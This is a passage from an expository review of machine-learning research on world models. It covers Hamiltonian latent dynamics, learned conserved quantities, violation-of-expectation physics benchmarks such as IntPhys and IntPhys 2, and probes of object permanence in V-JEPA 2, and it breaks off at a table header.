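Their test compares the latent state with the true positions and momenta. It first fits a function F that converts one into the other, and requires an R² above 0.9. It then takes J, the matrix of F's slopes, and checks that

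J A Jᵀ = cA

where c is a constant and A is the matrix that swaps positions with momenta and reverses one sign. The score for this part, called Sym, is zero for a perfect match and must be below 0.05.

For a system with one position and one momentum, the second condition means that F multiplies all small areas by the same factor. The unusual variables from the previous section, θ and ω + θ², pass because changing to them shears the plane without changing areas. The pair θ and ω + ω³ determines the state just as well but fails because it multiplies areas by 1 + 3ω², which varies with ω. The published test allows a different factor for each trajectory, to handle data with varying masses. It would therefore also accept the spring described by E², whose factor depends only on the energy.

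Higgins and colleagues used the test to develop HGN++, an improved version of HGN, and evaluated it on 13 datasets. The results below come from the version of the test that uses a neural network for F.

| Dataset | Steps before forecasts diverge | R² | Sym | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring | 937 | 0.99 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Mass and spring, varied | 568 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Two orbiting bodies | 447 | 0.91 | 0.22 | No |
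| Pendulum | 85 | 0.54 | 1.76 | No |
| Double pendulum | 6 | 0.40 | 0.28 | No |

HGN++ passed the test only on the two mass-and-spring datasets. For the orbiting bodies, it trained on 60 steps and forecast convincing frames for hundreds, but its latent motion differed visibly from the real motion. Pixel error was almost useless for choosing between good models. Among the best fifth, its correlation with how long forecasts stayed accurate was 0.07, compared with 0.59 for R².

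### Hamiltonian models since 2021

Later work has mostly used Hamilton's equations to keep long rollouts stable. In *LeHami* (2026), Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun put them into a world model that, like V-JEPA, predicts latent representations and has no decoder. They were concerned that a predictor can gradually shrink the spread of latent states. If the spread shrinks by 1 per cent at each step, 92 per cent of it remains after the 8 steps used in training, but only about 60 per cent remains after 50. A leapfrog step cannot shrink the total volume that a set of states occupies, whatever H the network has learned.

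LeHami encodes position from the frames and calculates momentum as the position's rate of change over the last four time steps. Its long forecasts of position beat those of two unconstrained predictors with the same encoder on four of five simulated systems. LeWorldModel, which uses a richer three-frame encoder, was still more accurate than LeHami on four of the five. Yalovetzky and colleagues point out that nothing in the training ties the learned H to physical energy. The guarantee about volume would hold even for a random H. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) applies a similar design to robots and other agents, with extra terms for friction and control. It presents Hamiltonian structure as a useful bias, rather than as something expected to emerge from minimising prediction error.

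### Learning what is worth conserving

Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), in *Noether Networks*, assumed less. Their method takes its name from Emmy Noether's theorem that each continuous symmetry of a system's laws has a matching conserved quantity, but it requires neither Hamilton's equations nor exact conservation. It trains a video predictor together with an embedding g, a network that turns frames into a short list of numbers. For each clip, the process is as follows:

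1. The predictor makes a first forecast of the coming frames.
2. The program measures how much g changes from one forecast frame to the next, and adjusts the predictor slightly to reduce that change.
3. The adjusted predictor makes a new forecast.
4. Training compares this second forecast with the real frames and updates both g and the predictor to make it more accurate.

The last step keeps g from becoming a constant, because a constant embedding would produce no adjustment and therefore no improvement. Training rewards g when holding it steady improves the forecast, even if the real value drifts a little.

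For real video, Alet and colleagues trained a model on only 311 sequences of objects sliding down a 20-degree ramp and hitting another object. The model received two frames and predicted the next 20, using an embedding of 64 numbers computed from two frames at a time. It slightly outperformed the same predictor without the embedding on all four measures of image quality, and its advantage was larger for later frames.

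Researchers mapped which parts of the frame most influenced the embedding to see what it held constant. One direction in the embedding accounted for 83.6 per cent of its variation and depended mainly on the sliding object, but also on the object on the table and the edge of the ramp. Another followed a human hand when one was in view, and a third seemed to track blue objects. Without the embedding, unfamiliar objects in the forecasts often turned into objects from the training clips. The network seems to have conserved roughly what was in the scene and what it looked like. The maps show which parts of the frame the network used but not what it computed from them, so they can't rule out that it conserved some quantity of motion. Mechanical energy is unlikely, because friction and collisions reduce it in these clips.

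### Starting from coordinates

The same researchers came much closer to the true conserved quantity when they supplied angle (q) and momentum (p) directly. They generated 41,460 candidate formulas for a simulated pendulum, kept the 210 that were nearly constant along real trajectories but not along random sequences, and chose the one that most improved forecasts. That formula was p² − 2.99 cos q, while the true expression in their units is p² − 3 cos q.

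Other methods that start from coordinates can count conserved quantities before identifying them. Each independent conserved quantity lowers the dimension of the region a trajectory can reach by one. A double pendulum has four state variables, so if a long chaotic trajectory spreads over a three-dimensional surface, one quantity must be constant. AI Poincaré, by Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark, estimates this dimension from points along trajectories, much as Chen and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of their footage. It can find that there are no conserved quantities, so it tests for conservation without assuming it.

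ConservNet, by Seungwoong Ha and Hawoong Jeong, is designed to learn the conserved quantity itself as a function. It trains a network to give the same output for every point on a trajectory, while a second loss term requires the outputs to spread out when noise moves the points off the trajectory. The second term rules out a constant function, but the network can still learn E² instead of the energy E. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), by Wetzel, Ha, Liu and colleagues, surveys such methods more broadly.

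Even with perfect coordinates, whether a quantity counts as conserved depends on the size of the region considered. Near any moving state of a pendulum with friction, one can label each path by the point where it crossed a nearby line, and the label stays constant along the path. The labels conflict only where all the paths spiral into the same resting point. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) therefore repeats the search over larger and larger regions and tracks which quantities remain conserved.

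Constants are even easier to find if the function can depend on time. The state at time zero never changes, and it can be computed from any later state using the elapsed time and the equation of motion. Saltzis and Tefas (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, built a network around such constants. It assumes Hamiltonian motion but no particular form for the constants, and uses them to forecast the state at any requested time. The network does not output energy directly, but a polynomial fitted to its outputs recovers energy with an R² of at least 0.944.

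### Accurate forecasts with drifting energy

A model can predict motion with low error and still fail to conserve energy. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a small study done as a course project at Yale, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on the coordinates of a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. The mean squared error of its rollouts was between 0.0003 and 0.006. Yet the energy along a rollout varied 7,500 times as much as in the true trajectories for the projectile, 23,000 times for the spring and 36,000 times for the pendulum. This happened even though the researchers gave the model a learned conserved quantity as input and nudged each step back towards the rollout's starting energy.

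Those ratios exaggerate the problem. True energy is constant, so the denominator is only the numerical error of the simulation, 0.00000063 for the pendulum. The standard deviation of energy in the generated trajectories was 0.023, less than 0.2 per cent of the range of about 14 units in the training data. However, the rollouts covered only one second, or half a swing cycle, and longer ones could drift further.

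The study also tried to learn energy with a black-box network. Its loss penalised changes in the output between neighbouring time steps and required different trajectories to have different values. The network matched the true energy with an R² of at least 0.996 when training also compared its output with the analytical energy at the first instant of each trajectory. Since energy is constant, that one label gives the correct value for the whole trajectory. Without these labels, R² fell to 0.71 for the projectile and below 0.001 for the other two systems.

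Part of the reason may be that neighbouring time steps were only 0.005 seconds apart, so even the pendulum's angle barely changed between them. A network that output the angle would have squared changes of about one four-thousandth of the angle's variance, so its loss would be very low even though the angle is not conserved. Bukowski and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

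Large video generators have a similar weakness. *PVBench* (2026) measured the motion of objects in clips from six current systems, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3. The systems were better at keeping shapes and general trajectories stable than at reproducing collisions, forces and changes in energy. Some of the models that produced the best-looking video ranked lower on physics.

### A conserved quantity from pixels without assuming one

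Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, found a conserved quantity from video without building conservation into the network, though only for a simulated pendulum. Bao trained the world model DreamerV3 on 204 clips of 120 frames each, with no physical labels, then froze it and searched its internal state for a quantity that stayed constant.

The search reduced the internal state to 12 numbers and considered every polynomial in them up to the fourth degree, a combination of 1,819 terms. It ranked the candidates by

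(average variance within a trajectory) / (total variance)

which is zero for a perfectly conserved quantity and close to one for a quantity that varies as much within a trajectory as across the whole dataset. E and E² score equally well here, so a second criterion favoured candidates that could generate the network's predicted motion through an equation like Hamilton's. Only afterwards did Bao compare the result with the true energy. In three separately trained models, the correlation was between 0.967 and 0.975.

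The same search on models trained on a pendulum that lost 17 per cent of its energy per period gave a best ratio between 0.983 and 0.994, compared with 0.003 to 0.012 without friction. So the method could detect the absence of a conserved quantity, which a Hamiltonian neural network cannot do.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Six untrained networks gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.91, and four exceeded 0.7. A random network that receives real frames can retain enough information about angle and velocity for a polynomial to compute the energy. The search also measured how constant the value was while the model received each new frame, so the steadiness came from the real pendulum's motion. The value drifted when the model ran on its own predictions.

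Bao therefore tested whether the drift mattered by pushing the internal state, at each step of a rollout, back towards the starting value of the energy-like conserved quantity. This reduced pixel error over 50 steps by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent in the three models. Holding a random polynomial constant instead raised the error by a median of 54 per cent. In one model, however, 3 of the 20 random polynomials did better than the energy-like quantity, and the best cut the error by 21.9 per cent. Bao had no explanation for this. He also fitted and tested the correction on the same 52 clips.

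In other recent work on pixels, Martini and colleagues' method recovered the pendulum's two state variables but did not find a conserved quantity on its own. The researchers introduced the energy themselves after training and found that curves of constant energy lined up with the trajectories in the latent space.

Bao's pendulum was simpler than ordinary footage because it had one moving part, no collisions and no outside forces. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) analysed a real video of a bouncing ball in which mechanical energy stayed nearly constant between bounces but dropped at each one. A search for a quantity that stays constant over the whole clip would therefore reject mechanical energy.

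## Surprise at impossible events

Researchers can check the energy a network learns against a known formula, but many everyday expectations about objects have no formula. For example, people expect a ball not to vanish behind a wall, turn into a cube or sink through a table. To test networks for these expectations, researchers borrowed the violation-of-expectation test from studies of infants, who also cannot report what they expect. The subject sees two scenes that match except that something impossible happens in one, and the researcher compares the reactions.

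Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used the method in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985). They showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept moving through the space where the box stood. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, and the researchers concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there and to block the screen.

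Researchers define a video network's "surprise" as the error between its forecast and what the clip shows next, because they can't time how long a network looks at an event.

### From prediction error to a verdict

Garrido and colleagues calculated V-JEPA's surprise over short windows of video, using its training loss with only the future hidden. From the first C frames of a window, called the context, the network forecasts the latent representation of the next M frames. With the encoders and predictor from training (E, E′ and P), the surprise is the error of that forecast:

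S = ‖P(E(first C frames)) − E′(all C + M frames)‖₁

The window then moves forward two frames and the calculation repeats. A clip's score is either the average or the largest of these errors. In training, the hidden blocks had run through the whole clip. When the researchers also hid the last quarter of each clip, to make training more like the test, the results seemed to get worse.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall. In the possible clip it comes out during the fourth window, and in the impossible clip it never does. The researchers film one pair of clips in a plain room and another in a busy one. All the errors in this table are invented.

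| Clip | Window 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain room, possible | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Plain room, impossible | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Busy room, possible | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Busy room, impossible | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Pairwise scoring depends only on which clip in a pair has the higher surprise. The network gets both pairs right, whether the score is the average or the maximum surprise. Guessing would get half of them right on average.

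Single-clip scoring classifies each clip separately, so the same threshold has to work in both rooms. No threshold works for the averages, because the possible clip in the busy room (0.58) scores higher than the impossible clip in the plain room (0.54). The maximum works better here because it captures the moment when the ball should have appeared. Any threshold on the maximum between 0.59 and 0.60 sorts all four clips correctly.

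V-JEPA's real errors follow a similar pattern. For object permanence on the IntPhys benchmark, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. The typical difference between the clips in a matched pair was 0.008, half the standard deviation among the possible clips. Comparing matched clips removes most of the variation between scenes, which would otherwise hide such a small difference.

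### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of clips, none of which it had trained on. IntPhys uses simple simulated scenes to test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity (objects do not jump from place to place). Its public development set has about 360 clips, matched pixel by pixel. GRASP has about 4,000 simulated clips and tests ten properties, including gravity, collision and support (an object pushed off a platform should fall). InfLevel has about 4,000 clips of real objects and tests permanence, gravity and solidity.

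V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys (95 per cent confidence interval 95 to 99), 66 per cent on GRASP (64 to 68) and 62 per cent on InfLevel (60 to 63). VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored close to chance under the same procedure. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored close to chance. They produce text rather than a forecast, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

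The researchers also ran the test on 20 untrained copies of V-JEPA with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about objects, but their errors still depend on the pixels, for example how much of the picture changes. If they choose correctly more than half the time, the clips probably contain a visual cue that gives the answer away. The table compares the untrained networks with five trained ones, which were smaller than the network that scored 98 per cent.

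| Benchmark | Property | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |

All these gains were statistically significant, as were those for gravity on GRASP and permanence on InfLevel. V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collision on GRASP. In Garrido and colleagues' reading, V-JEPA mostly handled properties of a single object well, but not interactions between objects. They suggested that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the few frames per second that V-JEPA receives. Two results do not fit this pattern, because V-JEPA did poorly on colour constancy,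 which concerns a single object, and well on support, which involves two.

V-JEPA may show no significant gain on InfLevel's gravity and solidity tests more because of its short memory than because of what it has learned about physics. In those tests, someone first shows the camera whether a container has been altered, for example whether a cup has a bottom. The test itself comes later, when the alteration is out of sight. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, so it has no access to the demonstration. When the researchers relabelled the clips as if every container were intact, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks. Under the new labels, the impossible gravity clips show an object falling through the cup and bouncing on the table, which is harder to predict than an object staying in the cup, regardless of what a network has learned.

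### How scoring changes the result

IntPhys also has a private test set with 3,600 clips for each property. Earlier researchers had collected human judgements for this set online. The table gives error rates for the largest V-JEPA model. For single clips, the error rate is the chance that a random clip of a possible event gets a higher surprise score than a random clip of an impossible one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

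| | Object permanence (%) | Shape constancy (%) | Continuity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: V-JEPA, average surprise | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pairs: humans | 12.5 | 14.5 | 30.0 |
| Single clips: V-JEPA, average surprise | 38.3 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| Single clips: V-JEPA, maximum surprise | 19.2 | 21.9 | 29.7 |
| Single clips: humans | 24.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 |

With average surprise, V-JEPA is almost perfect on pairs but wrong nearly 40 per cent of the time on single clips, even though its forecasts are the same in both cases. With maximum surprise, it does slightly better than people on single clips. Garrido and colleagues repeated the single-clip test with a smaller V-JEPA, which was wrong 40 to 42 per cent of the time even with maximum surprise. The smaller model was almost as good as the larger one on pairs, so networks with similar pairwise scores can differ greatly on single clips.

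The human figures are also a fairly low standard for comparison. The artificial-looking walls that hide objects in IntPhys made the test harder for people, according to *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025).

A stricter rule gives credit for a pair only if the model judges both clips correctly, judging each separately. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to test video language models on 168 pairs. Some pairs showed a possible and an impossible event. Others showed an expected event and a possible but unusual one, such as a ball that just misses a row of dominoes. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the clips right but none of the pairs, while guessing at random on each clip would get about a quarter of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 32.7 per cent of the pairs right and GPT-4o got 31.0 per cent. Without special training, all the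 open models scored below 25 per cent.

These models did much better on clips in which the expected thing happened. When dominoes fell without the ball touching them, GPT-4o attributed this to a transfer of energy that never took place. VideoLLaMA3, one of the open models, could identify the gap between the ball and the dominoes when the researchers asked about a single frame, so its wrong answers about the whole clip did not come from failing to see it. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models judged by what usually happens rather than by what the video showed.

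### Choosing the length of the context

Scores on prediction-based tests also depend on how many frames of context the network receives before it forecasts. Garrido and colleagues tried contexts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 frames in a 16-frame window. For each model and property on GRASP and InfLevel, they reported the highest score from any of these contexts.

Choosing the best context length inflates the scores somewhat. If a network guessed on 100 pairs, the best of five independent attempts would average about 56 per cent rather than 50. The real inflation is probably smaller, because results for neighbouring context lengths are related. The researchers chose the best context for every method they compared, so the gap between V-JEPA and the other methods is more reliable than the scores.

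Garrido and colleagues openly stated that they made this choice because they wanted to know the best performance each network could reach, and the benchmarks had no separate clips for choosing settings. But infants do not know in advance which property an experimenter is testing, so the researchers also tried giving the networks 2 frames of context throughout and having them predict the remaining 14. V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly.

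*Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a much worse result with the same split on GRASP. The original V-JEPA averaged 50.7 per cent over eight properties, no better than guessing. Further training on video raised this to 55.6 per cent, and a version that also learned from physical measurements over time reached 57.8. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two studies may have used different trained versions of V-JEPA, and *Time-JEPA* calculated the error from features at several depths of the network. For now, V-JEPA's 66 per cent on GRASP is best taken as what it can reach with favourable settings.

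The 98 per cent on IntPhys does not depend on choosing a context in this way. For that score, the researchers calculated the surprise for every context length and kept the lowest value at each starting frame. This also filters out errors from ordinary events that are hard to predict, such as a new object entering the picture.

### A harder benchmark

With V-JEPA's score on IntPhys so close to 100 per cent, Bordes and colleagues used the Unreal game engine to build a successor, IntPhys 2. Its 1,416 clips last about 10 seconds each and have realistic lighting, shadows and textures. They test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). In every test, something is hidden from view, either because an object covers it or because the camera turns away and then returns. Things stay hidden for longer than in most earlier benchmarks.

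Like the original, IntPhys 2 groups its clips into scenes of four. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, so rolling straight through is impossible. Without the brick, the ball should roll straight on, so changing course is impossible. Each movement therefore appears once as a possible event and once as an impossible one. A network that always assigned higher surprise to the change of course, with or without the brick, would get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50 per cent.

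People had little trouble with the new clips. Three viewers rated how plausible each one was, after watching ten examples in which everything behaved normally, and their majority verdict was right 96.44 per cent of the time on the main set. The models stayed close to chance:

| Model | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
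| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40 | 53.75 | 53.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| Humans | – | 96.44 | 92.44 |

The real gap between people and the predictive networks is wider than the gap in their scores. People judged each clip separately, whereas the networks only had to choose between two. The researchers also ran most models on the main set about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They ran the models on the held-out set only once, using the settings that had worked best on the main set. With only 172 pairs in the held-out set, a network that guessed at random would match or beat V-JEPA 2's 56.40 per cent about one time in 20.

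The first column of results complicates the idea that only networks like V-JEPA learn intuitive physics. Cosmos-4B scored 85 per cent on IntPhys, although Bordes and colleagues group it with the pixel predictors because it generates video by forecasting the compressed code from which its pictures are reconstructed. V-JEPA 2 scored 11 points lower than V-JEPA on the same test, despite training on much more video.

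Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory explains much of the drop on IntPhys 2, because a network that processes 16 frames at a time must either sample very few frames per second or leave out what happened before the object disappeared. But the networks also did poorly when the camera stayed still, the condition closest to the older benchmarks.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) found that V-JEPA 2 scored about 52 per cent on IntPhys 2. When they plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of clips, the curves for the possible and impossible versions were nearly the same, so a small amount of noise could decide which clip had the higher average surprise. This was true even of a pair that every model they tested got right.

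*PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 56.34 per cent on the main set for a more recent system, slightly below V-JEPA 2, which the paper leaves out of its comparison. The system describes the changes in a clip with a sequence of symbols, calculates how probable that sequence is, and picks the more probable clip as the possible one. Meta keeps the answers to the held-out set private, so researchers can get a score for that set only by submitting their model's answers to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*.

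Classifiers trained on labelled clips can score higher. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55 to 68 per cent on single clips, depending on the network and the property. Punzo and colleagues reached 73.9 per cent, counting a scene as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones. Random ranking would achieve this in one scene out of six. These classifiers learned from examples of impossible events, so their scores are not comparable with those based on a network's own surprise.

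### Does higher surprise mean understanding?

Researchers who study infants have long argued over a similar question. In the 1985 experiment, the screen swung through the full half circle in the impossible event instead of stopping early, so infants might have looked longer because they prefer to watch more movement. Garrido and colleagues note that experimenters reduce this problem "to some degree" by first showing infants an event until their interest fades. The infants in 1985 had already seen the full swing many times, so they should have looked longer at the shorter one, which was new to them. Critics have replied that infants who are not yet bored may prefer what is familiar, in this case the full swing.

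Baillargeon and her colleagues therefore ran a control experiment with the box beside the screen instead of behind it, which made the same full swing possible. If infants just liked more movement, they should still have looked longer at the full swing. They did not, which supported the original interpretation.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, applied the same logic to V-JEPA 2. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, they made one clip in which the sphere stopped at the height of the platform and another in which it kept falling. The network received the first 12 of 48 frames, and the researchers measured its error on the other 36. Across 256 versions of the scene, the average results were:

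| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. The higher error therefore came with the stop itself, perhaps because a sudden stop is harder to predict than a continued fall. The test with the opening alone could not have shown that the network had learned that unsupported objects fall.

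Hristov and colleagues then classified single clips using one threshold they had set on separate scenes. This classified 80.7 per cent of clips correctly over the opening but only 27.1 per cent over the platform, for an average of 53.9 per cent. It wrongly flagged as impossible about 69 per cent of the clips showing possible events, including every one in which the sphere landed normally on the platform.

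This experiment used one kind of simulated scene and a version of V-JEPA 2, so it does not overturn V-JEPA's result on IntPhys. V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent there cannot come from a fixed preference for one kind of movement, because such a preference would score only 50 per cent on the four-clip scenes. Simple visual cues are also an unlikely explanation, since the untrained networks scored only about 51 per cent. In those simple scenes, V-JEPA's forecasts depend on what the network has seen of the object before it disappears. The near-chance scores on IntPhys 2, however, are consistent with surprise that depends mostly on the type of movement, though they could also come from weak memory or noise.

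Surprise is even harder to interpret outside matched pairs. In another test, Hristov and colleagues took ordinary clips of objects interacting and replaced each short stretch of video with one repeated frame. Nothing moves in the altered version, so there should be nothing to predict, yet V-JEPA 2's average error went up. Changing the colours of a whole clip lowered the error, although the objects moved exactly as before.

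The researchers also tested DINO-WM, a world model for robots that predicts the result of an action. Giving it the opposite of the action actually taken raised its error by 0.003, so the model was using the information about actions. But a colour change that left the physics alone raised the error by 0.050, about 16 times as much, which makes a wrong action much harder to notice than a wrong colour from the error alone.

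Even a network that passed every matched pair might have learned only a rough version of the physics. A pair in which a ball either falls or hangs in the air cannot distinguish a network that predicts an acceleration of 9.8 m/s² from one that predicts 7 m/s². Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, make a similar criticism of IntPhys 2, and instead measure the motion in video generators' continuations of a clip. The generated balls often followed a convincing curve but fell with the wrong acceleration.

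## Objects that are out of sight

A surprise test produces a result only once a hidden object has reappeared or failed to reappear. It doesn't show what the network retained about the object while it was hidden, and several different abilities could produce a correct answer.

Suppose a ball rolls to the right along a table at 20 cm per second. As it reaches the 60 cm mark, someone lowers an opaque box over it and slides the box back to the left at the same speed, with the ball inside. Two seconds later the box is at the 20 cm mark. Four networks could make four different forecasts of where the ball is:

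| Ability | What it means | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Following an object from frame to frame while it is in view | No ball |
| Object permanence | Expecting an object to go on existing while something hides it | A ball at the 60 cm mark, where it was last in view |
| Extrapolation | Continuing an object's last visible motion | A ball at the 100 cm mark |
| Containment | Expecting an object to move with the box that holds it | A ball in the box, at the 20 cm mark |

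A network can locate a ball that rolls behind a screen by extrapolating its motion. If the ball enters a box instead, extrapolation places it on the open table, where the camera shows no ball. Assuming that the ball stays where it was last visible works only if the box doesn't move. A network that expects every hidden object to persist may still fail to track objects, for example by confusing two identical balls in full view.

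### Reading a prediction for a hidden region

The designers of ADEPT and PLATO supplied object-by-object representations, but V-JEPA 2 has no built-in place to keep a record of an object. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether its predictor keeps one anyway. They hid a region and examined what the unmodified released network filled in.

The researchers drew simple clips of a ball moving along a row, at 7.5 frames per second. Each clip has two versions that are identical up to a chosen moment, after which the ball carries on in the "present" version and is gone in the "absent" one. From that moment, the researchers withhold the strip along which the ball travels, so the encoder receives only the rest of each frame. Everything outside the strip is the same in both versions, so the network receives the same input for both.

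The predictor then estimates the representation of the missing strip, z. The encoder also processes both complete clips, which gives two representations to compare with z. The researchers make this comparison only at the place where the ball should be, and repeat it every two frames, or 0.27 seconds. Their main result is the share of 60 scenes in which z is nearer to the version with the ball present. A share of 0.92 means 55 of the 60 scenes, and does not measure the network's confidence.

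To measure how much nearer z is, they calculate a signed distance:

e = (‖z − z_absent‖₁ − ‖z − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

This is 1 if the prediction matches the present version exactly, −1 if it matches the absent version, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

A network that remembered nothing would probably fill the strip with background, which is close to the absent version, so it might not score one half. To measure this baseline, the researchers used clips that never showed a ball. They also scored a plain copy of the encoder's representation from the last frames that showed the ball. The table gives the share of scenes that came out as "present" for ViT-H, the middle of the three V-JEPA 2 sizes they tested.

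| Ball | Filling for the strip | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Prediction | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving | Prediction, ball never drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving | Copy of last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Stationary | Prediction | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Stationary | Prediction, ball never drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
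| Stationary | Copy of last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The moving ball disappears from the prediction within a single step. It travels only about 6 pixels in that time, in a picture 256 pixels wide, and even the copy, which leaves the ball where it was, scores 1.00, so poor extrapolation doesn't explain the failure. A stationary ball lasts longer. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H's prediction was closer to the version with the ball present in 41 per cent of scenes on average, compared with 16 per cent for the smaller ViT-L and 13 per cent for the larger ViT-g. The size of the ball made little difference.

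The fall from 0.92 to 0.00 reflects a small change in the signed distance, from +0.014 to −0.030. Without a ball, the distance was −0.094, so some trace of the ball remained, though too little to make the distance positive. Xie and Alanwar also placed the predictions on a line from the absent version (0) to the present one (1). Half a second after the moving ball was last visible, the prediction was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had been no ball and 0.87 for the copy.

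### Information that the predictor leaves unused

A linear probe on the encoder's representation of the complete clips detected the ball perfectly, even at a radius of 4 pixels. This shows only that the encoder registers a ball that is in view.

A test with a closed box is more informative. An opaque box closes over the ball and moves away. For the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip, a linear probe on the part of the representation that covers the box identified whether there was a ball inside with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it can combine frames of the closed box with earlier ones. The result does not show that the encoder could carry the information from one clip to the next.

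The predictor made little use of the information about whether the box held a ball. When the box opened after half a second and the researchers hid its interior from the predictor, the prediction was closer to the version with a ball than to the version without one in 5 per cent of scenes. When the box opened after two seconds, this fell to zero. A probe trained on the encoder's output, applied to the predictor's output, detected a ball in 2 per cent of scenes at half a second and in none later. But a new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished scenes with a ball from scenes without one at least 99 per cent of the time. The predictor's output therefore contains the information, but in a different form from the one the encoder uses for a visible ball.

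Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor mostly fills in a gap from its immediate surroundings. In one version of the test, they let the ball reappear in the last four frames, so it was visible at both ends of the gap. The result changed only at the step next to the reappearance, from 0.00 to 0.15.

ViT-H was an exception when the masking was closer to that used in V-JEPA 2's pretraining, where masks hid about 90 per cent of the picture throughout the clip. When the researchers kept their own mask in place for the whole clip but left the rest of the picture visible, ViT-H still lost the moving ball within about half a second. When they also hid a random 90 per cent of the surroundings, ViT-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, with shares between 0.87 and 1.00. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

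ViT-H can therefore predict a moving ball's path for about a second, but does so only when little other information is visible. When the background is visible all around the gap, filling it with more background may be easiest. This is the researchers' hypothesis, and they have not shown that it causes the failure.

### What training changes

The predictor can learn containment quickly. Xie and Alanwar kept the encoder frozen and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. They hid the inside of the box after it opened. For a ball carried in a moving box for half a second, the share of scenes classified as "present" rose from 0.05 to 1.00 after training. It was still 1.00 after 2.93 seconds, and it stayed at 0.00 when the box had never held a ball.

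The training clips came from the same program as the test clips, so a perfect score is not surprising. With backgrounds from real video, the share was 0.85 to 0.97. The predictor had learned to treat hidden balls as still present, but not to revise that prediction. When the last frames showed that the strip was empty, its prediction for the preceding gap still favoured a ball in at least 65 per cent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds.

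The same training raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. To test whether this gain was evidence that IntPhys measures object permanence, the researchers trained the predictor on other synthetic clips from the same program, without hiding the insides of boxes. In one set the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random position in every frame.

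| Training clips | Ball in a closed box | Moving ball after 1.07 s | IntPhys (%) |
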